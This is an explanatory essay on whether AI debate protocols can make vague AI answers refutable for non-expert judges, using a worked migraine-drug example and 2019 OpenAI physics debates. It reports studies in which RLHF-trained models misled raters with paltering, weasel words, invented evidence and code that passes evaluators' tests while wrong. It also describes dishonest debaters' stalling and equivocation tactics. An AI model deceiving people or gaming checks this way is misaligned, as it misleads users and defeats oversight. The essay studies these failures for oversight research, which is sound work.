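# Whether debate protocols can make vague AI claims refutable for lay verifiers

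## What AI debate is, and what makes a claim vague or refutable

AI debate is a proposed way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two systems argue over the answer to a question, and a judge who knows less than either reads the exchange and picks a winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the idea. Researchers treat it as an approach to "scalable oversight", the problem of getting useful supervision from people who could not have produced the answers themselves. Researchers studying debate mostly ask whether the judge ends up believing the right answer. That question assumes the answer is definite enough to be right or wrong, and AI systems don't always give one that is.

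Suppose a patient asks an AI system about a drug and it answers, "This medicine is generally well tolerated and may help many patients." It is hard to think of any result that would clearly count against this answer, even though it sounds informative. If a third of patients had nausea, someone could still call the drug "generally" well tolerated because two thirds did not. If a trial found no benefit at all, someone could still say that the drug "may" help.

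Medical researchers objected to this wording long before chatbots used it. In 2004, the CONSORT group, which writes standards for reporting clinical trials, singled out "the drug was generally well tolerated" as poor reporting practice, as *The Role of End-of-Life Issues* recounts. Such wording is still common. In *Adverse Event Reporting in Randomized Clinical Trials for Multiple Myeloma*, Najjar, McCarron and colleagues (2023) reviewed 65 trials of treatments for a blood cancer and found that 56 of the published reports used "well tolerated", "manageable", "acceptable" or a similar term. Among those reports that gave the rate of severe side effects, the median was 75%. The study found no association between these terms and the actual rates, though so few reports avoided the terms that it could easily have missed one. Even so, a term that researchers apply to treatments with such high rates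 does not rule out much.

### Four kinds of vagueness

From here on, a vague claim means a statement worded so loosely that it is unclear what would show it to be false. The medicine answer is vague in several ways, which need different repairs.

"Well tolerated" could mean that few patients stopped taking the drug, that few were seriously harmed, or that patients didn't much mind taking it. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) called it a "vague term that means different things to different people", according to The Pink Sheet's *FDA Advertising Enforcers Have Little Patience For "Well Tolerated" Drug Claims* (2010). In an argument, a speaker can equivocate by using the term in one sense to impress and switching to another when someone objects. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, an advertiser whose ad has more than one reasonable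 reading must have evidence for each of them, whichever one the advertiser meant.

"Generally" and "many" are vague for a different reason, which is that they set no threshold. Even if everyone agreed that tolerability means the share of patients who stop treatment, there would still be no number at which the claim became false. The FDA's *Adverse Reactions Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2006) discourages "well-tolerated" because it has "no commonly understood parameters", treats "rare" and "frequent" as little better, and recommends ranges such as fewer than 1 in 500. A model passage in the EQUATOR Network's *Harms*, a page of advice on reporting trials, reports that patients vomited 12 of 6,685 courses of one drug within half an hour of taking it. The same passage calls all the treatments "well tolerated", but the phrase does little damage there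 because a reader who disputes it can still hold the writer to the counts.

Hedging can also make a claim hard to refute, since "may help" is compatible with helping nobody. According to FTC guidance, "may" and "helps" are inadequate qualifiers, and consumers tend to hear "promising" or "preliminary" as praise for a product. A hedge can therefore protect the speaker without making the claim much less persuasive. But a claim can express uncertainty and still be refutable. If a debater gives a point a 70% probability, an opponent can attack that number as overconfident. Irving and colleagues suggest requiring such probabilities when an argument rests on several pieces of weak evidence.

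The last kind of vagueness is refusing to take a position. The patient presumably wanted to know whether to take the drug, but the answer contains no recommendation. This kind is hard to prohibit because "nobody knows" is sometimes the correct reply. Irving and colleagues would reward a debater for admitting ignorance only if it can also argue successfully that the ignorance is justified. This makes "the evidence does not settle this" a claim that an opponent can try to refute by producing evidence that does settle it.

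### Refutable for whom?

A claim is refutable if some finding, named in advance, would show it to be false. For a lay verifier, meaning a judge without expertise in the subject, such as an ordinary user, the claim must meet a stricter standard. If it is false, it must have some consequence that a check could expose, and the verifier must be able to carry out that check in the time available. A patient, for example, cannot use a finding that only a pharmacologist could obtain or recognise.

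Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) model this sort of reader mathematically in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*. The reader has a fixed stock of knowledge and tools, can ask the AI system only a limited number of questions, and may make mistakes while checking. In their running example, an AI system draws up a conference schedule and declares it free of conflicts. The organiser notices that a speaker called Lee is listed for both the keynote and a panel, and asks to see both listings. If the panel starts at 10:15 and the keynote ends at 10:30, the organiser can refute the claim just by comparing the two times.

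Passing a check is weaker evidence than failing one. In this model, a pass counts as evidence only if a false claim has a known chance of failing, however cleverly the AI system answers. If the schedule has to meet 100 requirements and violates one of them, an organiser who tests one requirement at random has a 1% chance of finding the conflict. Testing three raises the chance to only 3%, so although the claim is refutable in principle, passing three checks is little evidence that it is true.

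A more precise version of part of the medicine answer would be "in the drug's main trial, fewer than 5% of patients stopped taking it because of side effects". A patient who can open the trial report and find the right row can refute that in a few minutes if it is false. If she has no access to the report, or cannot tell which patients the percentage covers, her doctor can refute the claim but she cannot. Neither of them could refute the original wording. Zhang and colleagues restrict their model to statements with a definite truth value and hold the claim fixed throughout the review, so someone has to rewrite a vague claim before their guarantees can apply.

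### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version of debate, both systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a set limit. A human judge reads the whole exchange and decides which side gave the most true and useful information. One side's win is the other side's loss, so neither gains anything by going easy on its opponent. Irving and colleagues let the two systems choose their own answers, even the same one. Experimenters more often assign opposed answers, one right and one wrong, and count how often the right one wins. (Some AI researchers also use "debate" for several models discussing a problem and taking a majority vote. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) separates the two, and only the version with a judge matters here.)

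The 2018 paper illustrates the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one side has nothing to add that it expects would change the judge's mind. The debaters follow a single line of objection and reply instead of listing everything relevant to Alaska and Bali, on the theory that each strong player will steer the debate toward the other's weakest point.

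Alice is also not allowed to say "Wait, no, Hawaii!" halfway through. Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska, so switching loses. An experiment in the same paper suggests how much it helps the honest player when the liar has to commit to a claim. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to a judge program that saw nothing else. One program argued for the true digit and the other lied. The honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74.4% when the liar could leave the digit open. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, since any wrong guess by the judge counted as a win for a liar who had named nothing, while a named digit left the judge only two options to compare. A vague claim in ordinary language gives its speaker a similar advantage, because there are more ways for it to turn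 out right.

The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues state as their central claim, that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Their informal games with human players show why this might be true. Two people see a photograph that the judge cannot see. Alice says, truthfully, that it shows a cat and that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who is claiming it's a dog, says the green spot is a blade of grass. Alice points out that grass would continue above or below the spot. Every lie has to fit the surrounding facts, and each new claim made to explain a mismatch gives the opponent something else to attack. Irving and colleagues report that the honest player usually won these games, but they had run no formal experiment, and they say that whether the claim holds in any given setting is an empirical question.

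If debate works, a judge might settle questions far beyond their own ability. A novice at the board game Go cannot tell whether a champion's move is best, but can ask one copy of a strong program for the move, another copy for the best reply, and so on to the end of the game, and then count the score. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), a plain-language account of the proposal, compares the judge to a jury listening to expert witnesses. There is also a theoretical result that two perfect debaters let a limited judge decide many problems the judge could not solve or check alone.

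The Go analogy relies on rules that determine who won, and vague claims have no such rules. If two debaters argue over whether a drug is "generally well tolerated", each can be correct by its own reading, and the judge has no score to decide between them. The bet also concerns lies, and it isn't obvious that a sufficiently vague sentence is a lie.

### Consultancy

To find out whether the second debater adds anything, researchers need a comparison without one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy for this, in which the judge talks with a single expert, the consultant, who argues for one answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, and the judge knows it may be either. The judge can ask questions. The consultant gets twice a debater's word allowance, so the judge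 sees about as much argument per round as in a debate.

Michael and colleagues designed this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots in which people rate a model's outputs and training pushes the model toward outputs they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true answers from false ones, the training rewards sounding truthful. A consultant's vague answer can go unchallenged for the same reason. Only the judge could press the consultant on what "well tolerated" means, and the judge may not know that there is anything to ask.

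Consultancy is arguably too easy for debate to beat. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) acknowledges that assigning the consultant's side by coin flip probably makes it a weak baseline, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* similarly criticizes forcing a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse. One alternative is open consultancy, where the consultant picks its own side. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses another, double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither side replies to the other. Any advantage of debate over double consultancy must then come from the debaters' refutations. This seems the most informative comparison for vague claims, because a second speech that ignores the first does nothing to make the first more precise.

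### The judge in training and the user at home

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly for training. The judge's verdicts shape the systems, and afterward a system can state its answer without a debate. The patient reading about her medicine may therefore never see an opponent. Zhang and colleagues observe that someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a position much like that of the judge in consultancy, except that no coin flip decides which answer the model argues for.

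A judge's mistakes in training can become a model's habits, while a user's mistake mostly harms that user. A model that learns that judges let "generally" pass, for example, will presumably keep using it. Debate could help the patient indirectly, by training systems to give answers that survive an opponent, or directly, by setting a second system against the first while she reads. Good results with one approach only suggest that the other would work. The direct approach also has to overcome what *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls automation bias, roughly the tendency to go along with what a machine recommends. Consultancy can already induce this bias.

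Human judges are slow and expensive, so many debate experiments use a weaker language model instead, as in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. This is a reasonable way to run thousands of debates, but a weak model is a doubtful substitute for a lay verifier such as a patient. The finding in the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) is a direct reason not to assume that people and weak models respond to arguments alike.

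### What a protocol has to get done

Whoever the judge is, a debate about the medicine answer has to get through five steps before the answer is refutable for the patient:

1. Fix the claim. The first system must replace "generally well tolerated" with a statement such as the one about fewer than 5% of patients stopping treatment, and stick to it.
2. Narrow the dispute. The second system picks the part it thinks is false, perhaps the percentage, perhaps the choice of trial, and the argument stays there.
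3. Extract commitments. Under questioning, the first system says which patients it counted and what it counted as stopping, in words that its opponent can later quote back to the judge.
4. Assign the burden of proof, the rule that says which side must support or refute a claim and who loses if nobody does. If neither system produces the trial report, the patient needs to know whether to treat the claim as standing or fallen.
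5. Carry out the check. She opens the report, finds the row, and compares two numbers.

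## Why AI answers are vague, and how to turn one into a claim that could be false

One possible cause of vague AI answers is RLHF, the training on human ratings that consultancy was built to imitate. A rater who cannot check an answer may still dislike one that disappoints, and an answer that rules nothing out rarely disappoints anyone. Evidence shows that training on approval makes bad answers harder to catch, but vague wording is only one of the ways this happens, and possibly not the main one.

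### What training on approval does to answers

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined bullshit as speech produced with indifference to its truth. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to language models and looked for four forms of it. Empty rhetoric is fluent language that contains nothing useful to the reader. Weasel words are qualifiers and anonymous authorities used to avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases", which resembles the medicine answer. Paltering is misleading people with a literal truth, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its risks. An unverified claim is a confident assertion made without evidence.

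Only empty rhetoric and weasel words are vague in the sense used here. Unverified claims are often easy to refute. If a shopping assistant says a microwave has a quick-start button, and that feature isn't in the product data, the customer can check by looking at the microwave.

Most of the evidence comes from a simulated shop called Marketplace. The assistant has a table of product features, some of them blank, while the customer sees only prices and asks which product has a particular feature. Liang and colleagues compared small Llama models before and after RLHF that rewarded immediate customer satisfaction. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, read the replies and marked which of the four forms each contained. They repeated the comparison on BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant, and on a set of political questions. All four forms became more common everywhere:

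| Rise after RLHF | Marketplace | BullshitEval | Political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
| Weasel words | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Paltering | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

The paper's text does not specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. Either way, the numbers are large only for the shop. The effect may be so much bigger there because an honest shop assistant often has to tell a customer that no product fits.

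Weasel words rose least in the shop, and another result helps explain this. When the product data left a feature blank, one of the models claimed that the product had the feature 20.9% of the time before RLHF and 84.5% after. The share of replies that left the matter open fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. So the training mostly replaced "I don't know" with a definite yes, which is worse for the customer but gives her a claim she can refute.

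In one example of a vague reply, a customer asks which of three televisions has HDR, a display feature, and the data don't specify it for any of them. Before RLHF, the model answers that it has no information on this, guesses at one television, and recommends checking the specifications page. After RLHF, it answers that two of the televisions are "likely" to have HDR and "might" meet the customer's needs. Both replies hedge, but the customer learns from the first what information is missing and where to look. The second implies a yes, yet would still be defensible if neither television had HDR.

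The scoring may be unreliable. The instructions to o3-mini listed "some", "many", "might" and "could" as signs of weasel words, so a justified hedge could count against a reply. People also disagreed about what to flag. In a check with 1,200 participants, ten people judged each reply for each form, and their agreement on weasel words was barely better than chance (0.03 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). O3-mini matched the majority 83.3% of the time, but one label was so common that chance alone would produce much of this agreement. When another 300 people read the model's reasoning first, about 90% of their judgments on weasel words matched the model's, though the reasoning may have persuaded them.

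The low agreement is some evidence for the worry about consultancy, that a judge left alone with one speaker won't notice a vague phrase.

It's also not clear that vague wording does the most harm. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each form harmed customers who acted on the advice. After RLHF, weasel words did no detectable harm, while the harm from paltering had nearly doubled. A protocol that removed every "may" and "many" from the shop assistant's replies would leave paltering, the most harmful form, untouched.

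An older experiment found that RLHF can make people accept more wrong answers even when those answers are definite claims. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, had a model choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, they accepted 41.0% of its answers before RLHF and 65.1% afterward. With a reward based on general chat preferences, the figure rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model had barely become more accurate, but it had learned to cherry-pick or invent evidence and to build consistent arguments for false answers.

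Wen and colleagues saw something similar with computer programs. In a pilot, evaluators checked each program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model wrote programs that were harder to read and could pass the evaluators' tests while being wrong. This happened even though "this program works" is a very definite claim and the evaluators were computer science or electronic engineering students who could run the code.

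Both papers trained small models that are now old, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over to current systems.

### Overconfidence is a different fault

Even if approval rewards vagueness, it may not reward hedging. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) had a publicly available reward model, which stands in for human raters during RLHF, score ways of beginning an answer about a capital city. Plain openings such as "It's" averaged 4.03, openings that stressed certainty averaged 0.82, and hedges such as "I'm not sure, maybe it's" averaged −1.86. The human choices behind that reward model leaned slightly the same way. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that people rejected and 4.47% of those they preferred.

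These results are compatible with the rise in weasel words, because the two studies looked at different kinds of hedge. One kind expresses the speaker's doubt about a definite claim ("I'm not sure, maybe it's Nouakchott"), while the other makes the claim itself unclear ("may help many patients"). A model that says it is certain of the wrong city is overconfident but not vague, and anyone with an atlas can refute it. A model can also be both overconfident and vague ("this medicine is definitely well tolerated by most people"). My guess is that raters like this combination, since it sounds assured and is hard to prove wrong, but neither study tested it.

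If a developer punished every hedge to make answers more definite, the model would probably learn to state guesses as facts. A protocol should instead push a speaker to say exactly what it is unsure of and how unsure it is.

### Rewriting the medicine answer

The answer to repair is "This medicine is generally well tolerated and may help many patients." Suppose that the drug is meant to prevent migraines, and that its main trial, published in 2024, gave 500 adults the drug and another 500 a placebo for twelve weeks. (The drug and all of its numbers are invented.)

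The first step is to list what the sentence could mean. "Well tolerated" could mean that few patients stopped taking the drug, few were seriously harmed, or few were much bothered by it. "Help" could mean fewer migraines or milder ones. It could also mean an improvement on how the patients were before, or on how they would have been without the drug. This last distinction is easy to miss, but it matters because people given a placebo often improve too.

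Someone then has to choose among these readings. This patient mainly wants to know whether she will have to stop taking the drug and whether she will have fewer migraines, so those are sensible readings to start with. Severe side effects deserve a separate claim. The rewrite can keep two readings when both matter to the person asking.

The chosen readings still need details:

- The population is the 1,000 adults in the trial, all of whom had at least four migraine days a month.
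- The comparison is with the placebo group.
- The quantities are thresholds, such as 5% of patients stopping.
- The date is that of the 2024 report, and the period is twelve weeks. Without a date, a speaker can answer any later finding by saying that the claim was true at the time.

All of this could go into one long sentence, but a long sentence creates a new problem. If an opponent shows that too many patients stopped, the speaker can reply that the drug works, and a judge may decide that the sentence was right on the whole. Splitting it into single claims prevents this, because each can fail without the others:

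| Claim about the trial | Finding that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5% of patients on the drug stopped because of side effects. | 25 or more of the 500 stopped for that reason. |
| Fewer than 2% of patients on the drug had a severe side effect. | 10 or more of the 500 had one. |
| At least 40% of patients on the drug had their migraine days cut by half or more. | Fewer than 200 of the 500 did. |
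| That share was at least 15 percentage points higher than with placebo. | The gap was smaller than 15 points. |

The patient now checks these claims against the trial report. Side effects led 31 patients on the drug (6.2%) to stop taking it, so the first claim is false. Six patients had a severe side effect, so the second stands. Migraine days fell by half or more for 230 patients on the drug (46%) and 140 on placebo (28%), so the other two also stand. None of these results would have refuted the original sentence, since 469 of the 500 patients on the drug did not stop because of side effects.

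The answer still leaves open whether she should take the drug. The trial alone can't settle that, because the choice also depends on how much she minds migraines and side effects. But a recommendation can at least include reasons that someone could refute, for example that the extra patients who got this much relief (18 in 100) outnumber those who stopped because of side effects (about 6 in 100).

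Forecasters test whether a rewrite is precise enough by imagining someone who knows every fact, including future ones, and asking whether that person could settle the question without asking what any of the words mean. Someone who knew everything that happened to every patient would still not know whether the drug was "generally well tolerated", but could immediately settle all four claims in the table. A lay verifier needs more than a claim that passes this test, because she still has to find the facts.

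Fact-checking software automates part of this work. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023, splits a long answer into short factual statements and measures the share that a reference source supports. Claimify, which Metropolitansky and Larson published in 2025, also handles ambiguous sentences, and leaves a sentence out when the context does not show which reading is right. This caution makes sense for a fact-checker, which should not invent claims and then mark them wrong. It helps less with the medicine answer, because the context does not give the threshold either, and leaving the sentence out would protect the speaker from an unfair reading but give the patient nothing to check.

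### How a rewrite goes wrong

The medicine example is fairly easy because the sentence has only a few readings. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe a much harder case in *Writeup*, an account of debate experiments at OpenAI in 2019. Their debaters, who had 250 characters for an argument, were arguing about an iceberg with an air bubble inside it and kept using the phrase "the displacement due to the iceberg". "The iceberg" could include the air or only the ice. The displacement could be the volume of ice under the waterline or the water pushed aside by the ice's weight, and "weight" had two meanings that gave slightly different numbers. These three choices allow up to eight readings, and any one of the choices could determine whether a statement was true.

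Barnes and colleagues point out that the honest debater will inevitably say ambiguous things too, so the judge cannot solve this by making the vague speaker lose. Splitting an argument into smaller claims can make the ambiguity worse. A small claim is easier to judge, but it has lost the surrounding sentences that showed what its words meant. The claims in the table are clear only because they all refer to a trial that the text has already described. A judge who saw only the second row would not know which drug it was about or who had counted a side effect as severe.

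A rewrite can also add precision that the speaker never asserted. Nobody said 5%. If the first claim in the table fails, then a claim has failed that the rewriter made up, and the speaker can fairly object that 6.2% is still well tolerated. The natural solution is to ask the speaker what it meant, but this assumes that it meant something in particular. Liang and colleagues measured how closely a model's assertions follow its own beliefs. They estimated the probability that the model gave to a statement, recorded whether the model then asserted it, and subtracted the strength of the correlation between the two from 1:

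Bullshit Index = 1 − |correlation between belief and assertion|

A score near 0 means that assertions depend closely on beliefs (or systematically reverse them, as a consistent liar's would), and a score near 1 means that the two are almost unrelated. RLHF raised the score by 0.285 in the shop. If a model says "well tolerated" because people like the phrase, there may be no intended threshold behind it. In that case, asking for a threshold gets a new commitment from the model, which is useful but doesn't explain the original sentence. A judge who treats it as an explanation may wrongly conclude that the model had evidence for the number all along.

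Dropping a justified qualification is the opposite mistake. If the model wrote "the drug probably reduces migraines, though there has been only one trial", rewriting it as "the drug reduces migraines" would make the claim easier to refute but overstate the evidence. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, 25 participants answered questions about obscure capital cities with help from an AI system. They chose to rely on its answer about 90% of the time when it began with a plain statement, about as often as when it began by stressing certainty. When it began with a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. Deleting "probably" could therefore stop some readers from checking the claim. A model trained on human approval may well tend to delete it, given how the reward model scored hedges.

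Whoever chooses the reading also gains power. An opponent would like "well tolerated" to mean that nobody had side effects, which is false of almost any drug, while the speaker would like it to mean that nobody died. Even a reasonable reading can mislead. In the cancer trials that Najjar and colleagues reviewed, severe side effects were very common, yet people with a dangerous illness might well stay on a treatment that makes them feel terrible. "Fewer than 5% stopped taking it" could therefore be precise, true and easy to check, and still mislead such a patient about how severe the side effects are. The risk of this kind of paltering is the main reason to give severe side effects their own row in the table.

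Keeping the original sentence beside the rewrite helps with all of these mistakes, because the judge can see which words came from the speaker and which from the rewriter. A refutation then counts only against the reading it refutes. The burden of proof determines who should have to supply the missing threshold, and debates need separate rules for debaters who switch readings partway through.

### Questions without a definite answer

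Some questions fail the forecasters' test however carefully someone words the answer. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, and new facts about viruses would probably not end the disagreement. Bhella (2016) argues that they are alive and says that the question depends on how one defines life. An opponent in the same exchange replies that if reproduction is enough, some minerals that seed new crystals might have to count as living. According to the University of Warwick's *On the Edge of Life*, "life" has more than a hundred definitions, with no apparent consensus among biologists.

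Rewriting a vague answer can help up to a point. A biologist could refute "Viruses are not alive if life requires a metabolism of one's own" by finding a virus with its own metabolism. But the person asking may want to know which definition of life to use, which an experiment can't determine.

Debate researchers have proposed asking the judge which of two answers is better instead of what is true. Barnes and colleagues already used somewhat similar rules in 2019, when the judge decided whether a claim together with an objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. Under such a rule, a debater asked whether viruses are alive can beat a flat "yes" with "it depends on the definition, and here is how", and nobody has to settle the question. The rule also helps when a question turns out to be less clear than it looked. Barnes and colleagues tried to choose physics problems with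 one right answer, but while writing the dishonest side's arguments, they found a reasonable case for a different answer to several of them.

The drawback is that "better" is itself vague. No finding named in advance would show that one answer is not better than another, so the judge's verdict is not held to the standard that the debaters' claims have to meet. An answer can also win by being less bad than its rival, and a reader who hears only that it won may take it to be true.

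*Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested how models make this kind of comparison on questions where people disagree, including moral dilemmas, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Five models were fairly neutral when they answered directly and had an explicit option to call the question debatable. When the same models compared a case for each side on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, they mostly picked a winner, although they could declare a tie. On most kinds of question, models were also less neutral when they judged a debate than when they answered alone, with a few exceptions among the Llama models. A judge's neutrality stayed much the same whichever models debated, which suggests that the arguments had little effect on it.

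One question was whether cranberry juice helps prevent urinary tract infections. The studies are mixed, and Radharapu and colleagues report that judges tended to default to "no" in such cases. A patient who saw only the verdict would get a definite answer without learning that the evidence was divided. When judges scored each side's case separately, they often gave both the same mark if both were well written. This scoring is neutral in a sense, but it rewards good presentation and provides little information about the state of the evidence.

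I don't think this settles whether the proposal itself works. The experimenters assigned one debater to each side, so nobody argued that the question had no definite answer, and the judge had to reach that conclusion alone. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and Radharapu and colleagues accept that a neutral answer isn't always appropriate for a disputed question. A fairer test would let a debater defend "the studies conflict" against an opponent who says they don't. The opponent could try to refute that claim about the studies by showing that the better trials all agree.

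## How debaters avoid being pinned down, and what narrowing the dispute achieves

Rewriting a vague claim helps only if the speaker then has to stand by the new wording. In a debate, the opponent has to hold the speaker to it. In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI found that opponents who were in the right often couldn't do this, so they changed the rules to make each debate narrow to one small claim. The new rules left less room for dodging questions, but they also revealed that a debater can defend a short claim under one meaning and use it under another.

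### Physics puzzles and judges who know little physics

The team used people in place of AI systems. Two people who understood a physics problem argued over it, one honestly defending the correct answer and the other defending a clearly worse one. A judge who did not know the physics picked the winner. A physicist whose pay depends on how good their answers look to a layperson has much the same incentive as a model trained on lay ratings, so rules that get honest answers from the physicist might also work on the model.

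The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little calculation but are easy to get wrong. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. The team looked for puzzles that their debaters could answer reliably but that smart, attentive judges often got wrong. They avoided any puzzle that one argument could settle, since the debate would end at once.

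The team wanted judges to find the correct answer more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read and decide. They had first planned a more standard experiment, in which many online workers would judge each debate. They would have compared these workers' accuracy with that of people who had read nothing and people who had read a single explanation of a right or wrong answer. They dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. They also wanted to know quickly whether honesty had a large, obvious advantage, which takes far fewer debates than measuring a small one.

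The findings don't come from a controlled comparison, and Barnes and colleagues describe the failures without saying how often they happened. Most of the testing took place within the team, and in at least one debate Barnes argued both sides. When the podcaster Daniel Filan interviewed her in 2021, she said that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for the work. Work like this can show that a dishonest tactic exists and explain why it succeeds, but not how common the tactic would be among AI systems or how much any rule change improved the judges' accuracy.

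### Dodging the question

At first the debaters took turns writing whatever they liked in up to 350 characters. The honest debater was supposed to keep the discussion on the flaw in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater could often avoid discussing it.

The simplest way to evade a question was to ignore it. The judge had trouble keeping track of which objections had been answered, so they might not notice an unanswered one. A debater could also pretend to misunderstand a question, or complain that it was too poorly specified to answer. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater asked what "the density varying" meant, suggested one possible meaning, and added a new question for the honest side to answer. Barnes and colleagues say this was stalling.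 A judge would have found that hard to tell, because a careful debater should sometimes ask what a phrase means.

A dishonest debater could also control how the judge approached the problem by breaking it down in an unhelpful way and filling in the pieces with true statements that led to the wrong answer. With the migraine drug, for example, a debater might treat "Will I be able to stay on it?" as a question about severe side effects, and report truthfully that only 6 of 500 patients had any. An opponent who checks that number will find it correct. The team noticed that the honest side did worse when it spent the debate attacking a misleading framework than when it got to build its own argument.

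Many of these debates turned into two people repeating the most persuasive parts of their cases. The results were still unreliable when the team brought in smart, motivated judges who could talk with the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate.

Barnes told Filan that she thought noticing the evasions took more than careful reading. If two physicists each say that the other has made a mistake, and you know nothing about the subject, you can't tell from close reading which accusation to follow up, but the physicists can. So the team looked for rules that would use the debaters' knowledge to choose which points to pursue.

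### Shrinking the dispute to one claim

The rules that the team had settled on by the end of 2019 work like this:

1. Both debaters write their arguments at the same time, so neither gains by going first. Each argument consists of a main claim and two to four supporting claims, with a limit of 250 characters for the whole thing.
2. Each debater reads the other's argument and objects to particular claims in it, or to the way the claims fit together. The objections also have to fit into 250 characters.
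3. Each debater concedes or contests every objection to its own argument.
4. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, in which one side defends the claim and the other defends the objection.
5. The rounds continue until they reach a set limit or no contested objections remain.
6. The judge decides who won the last round, and that side wins the whole debate. The judge can read earlier rounds, but only to understand what the last claims mean.

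Suppose an AI system says that fewer than 5% of patients on a migraine drug stopped taking it because of side effects. It says that the trial gave 500 people the drug and that 20 of them stopped for this reason. The opponent agrees about the 500 but says that 31 stopped. In the next round, the first system defends its number by citing 12 patients who stopped because of nausea and 8 because of dizziness. The opponent objects that this leaves out 11 who stopped because of drowsiness. The patient judging the debate now only has to look for a row on drowsiness in the trial report, and doesn't need an opinion on whether the drug is well tolerated or on anything else the systems said about it.

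Under these rules, a debater must concede or contest each objection, so it can't leave one unanswered. It also can't change the subject by asking its own question, because the next round is about the selected objection.

Much then depends on who chooses the next question. The 2019 rules left this open, and to be cautious the team let the dishonest debater choose. Later they tried picking one debater at random, but a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question whenever it was picked, so the debate never reached anything the judge could understand. In *Debate update*, a December 2020 follow-up, Barnes and Christiano describe a fix in which a debater gives up a small part of its score to choose. After each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do so. If only one is willing, it chooses where to go next, and if both are, one is picked at random to choose. If neither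 is, the debate ends.

An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept a penalty several times, because it will recover the loss when the mistake is exposed, whereas a dishonest debater facing a sound argument takes the penalty and finds no mistake. This only works if the honest debater knows where the mistake is, which is doubtful for very long arguments. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) therefore has the debater making the argument pick which subclaim to pursue, using probabilities that its opponent has assigned.

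Narrowing also gives debaters a new way to use misleading frameworks. If every claim in a misleading argument is true and the debate has to move into one of them, the honest debater loses whichever claim is chosen. The 2019 rules allowed objections to an argument's overall structure for this reason. Barnes and Christiano made the option explicit by adding a question to every round about which main answer is better, given everything the two sides have just said. An opponent could then accept that only 6 patients had severe side effects and spend the next round on whether the patient can use that number to predict if she will be able to stay on the drug.

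If the patient finds the missing 11 patients, she knows the 5% claim is false, but if the first system's list is complete, she knows only that this objection failed. To accept the claim, she has to assume that the opponent would have raised a better objection if there were one. Barnes similarly told Filan that a single transcript should not necessarily convince the judge, because it is persuasive only on the assumption that both sides played well everywhere else. That assumption may be reasonable for systems that have trained on debates for a long time, but a user at home who sees one debate between two systems has less reason to make it.

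### One phrase, two meanings

Once debates came down to a single short claim, the team kept running into arguments about what the claim meant. In general form, the dishonest debater wants to establish a conclusion Y and argues:

- X is true.
- X implies Y.
- Therefore Y.

X is ambiguous between X1, which is true but does not imply Y, and X2, which implies Y but is false. The argument is bad because no single reading of X makes both steps work. But the rules have the debaters examine only one step at a time. If the opponent disputes that X is true, the debater says it meant X1. If the opponent disputes that X implies Y, the debater says it meant X2. Either way, the debater wins the last round and therefore the debate. Barnes and colleagues compare this to the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

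In the iceberg debates, an iceberg with a pocket of air inside floats in a tub of water, and the air escapes. The dishonest debater argued that the iceberg then sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. Here X is "the iceberg's displacement increases" and Y is "the water spills over".

We can see what is wrong with this by using invented numbers. Suppose the ice weighs 900 kilograms. A floating object pushes aside its own weight of water, so the ice pushes aside 900 litres (ignoring the tiny weight of the air). Suppose also that, at the start, 800 litres of ice and all 100 litres of the air pocket are below the waterline. When the air escapes and water replaces it, the ice sinks until 900 litres of ice are below the waterline.

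| Volume below the waterline | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
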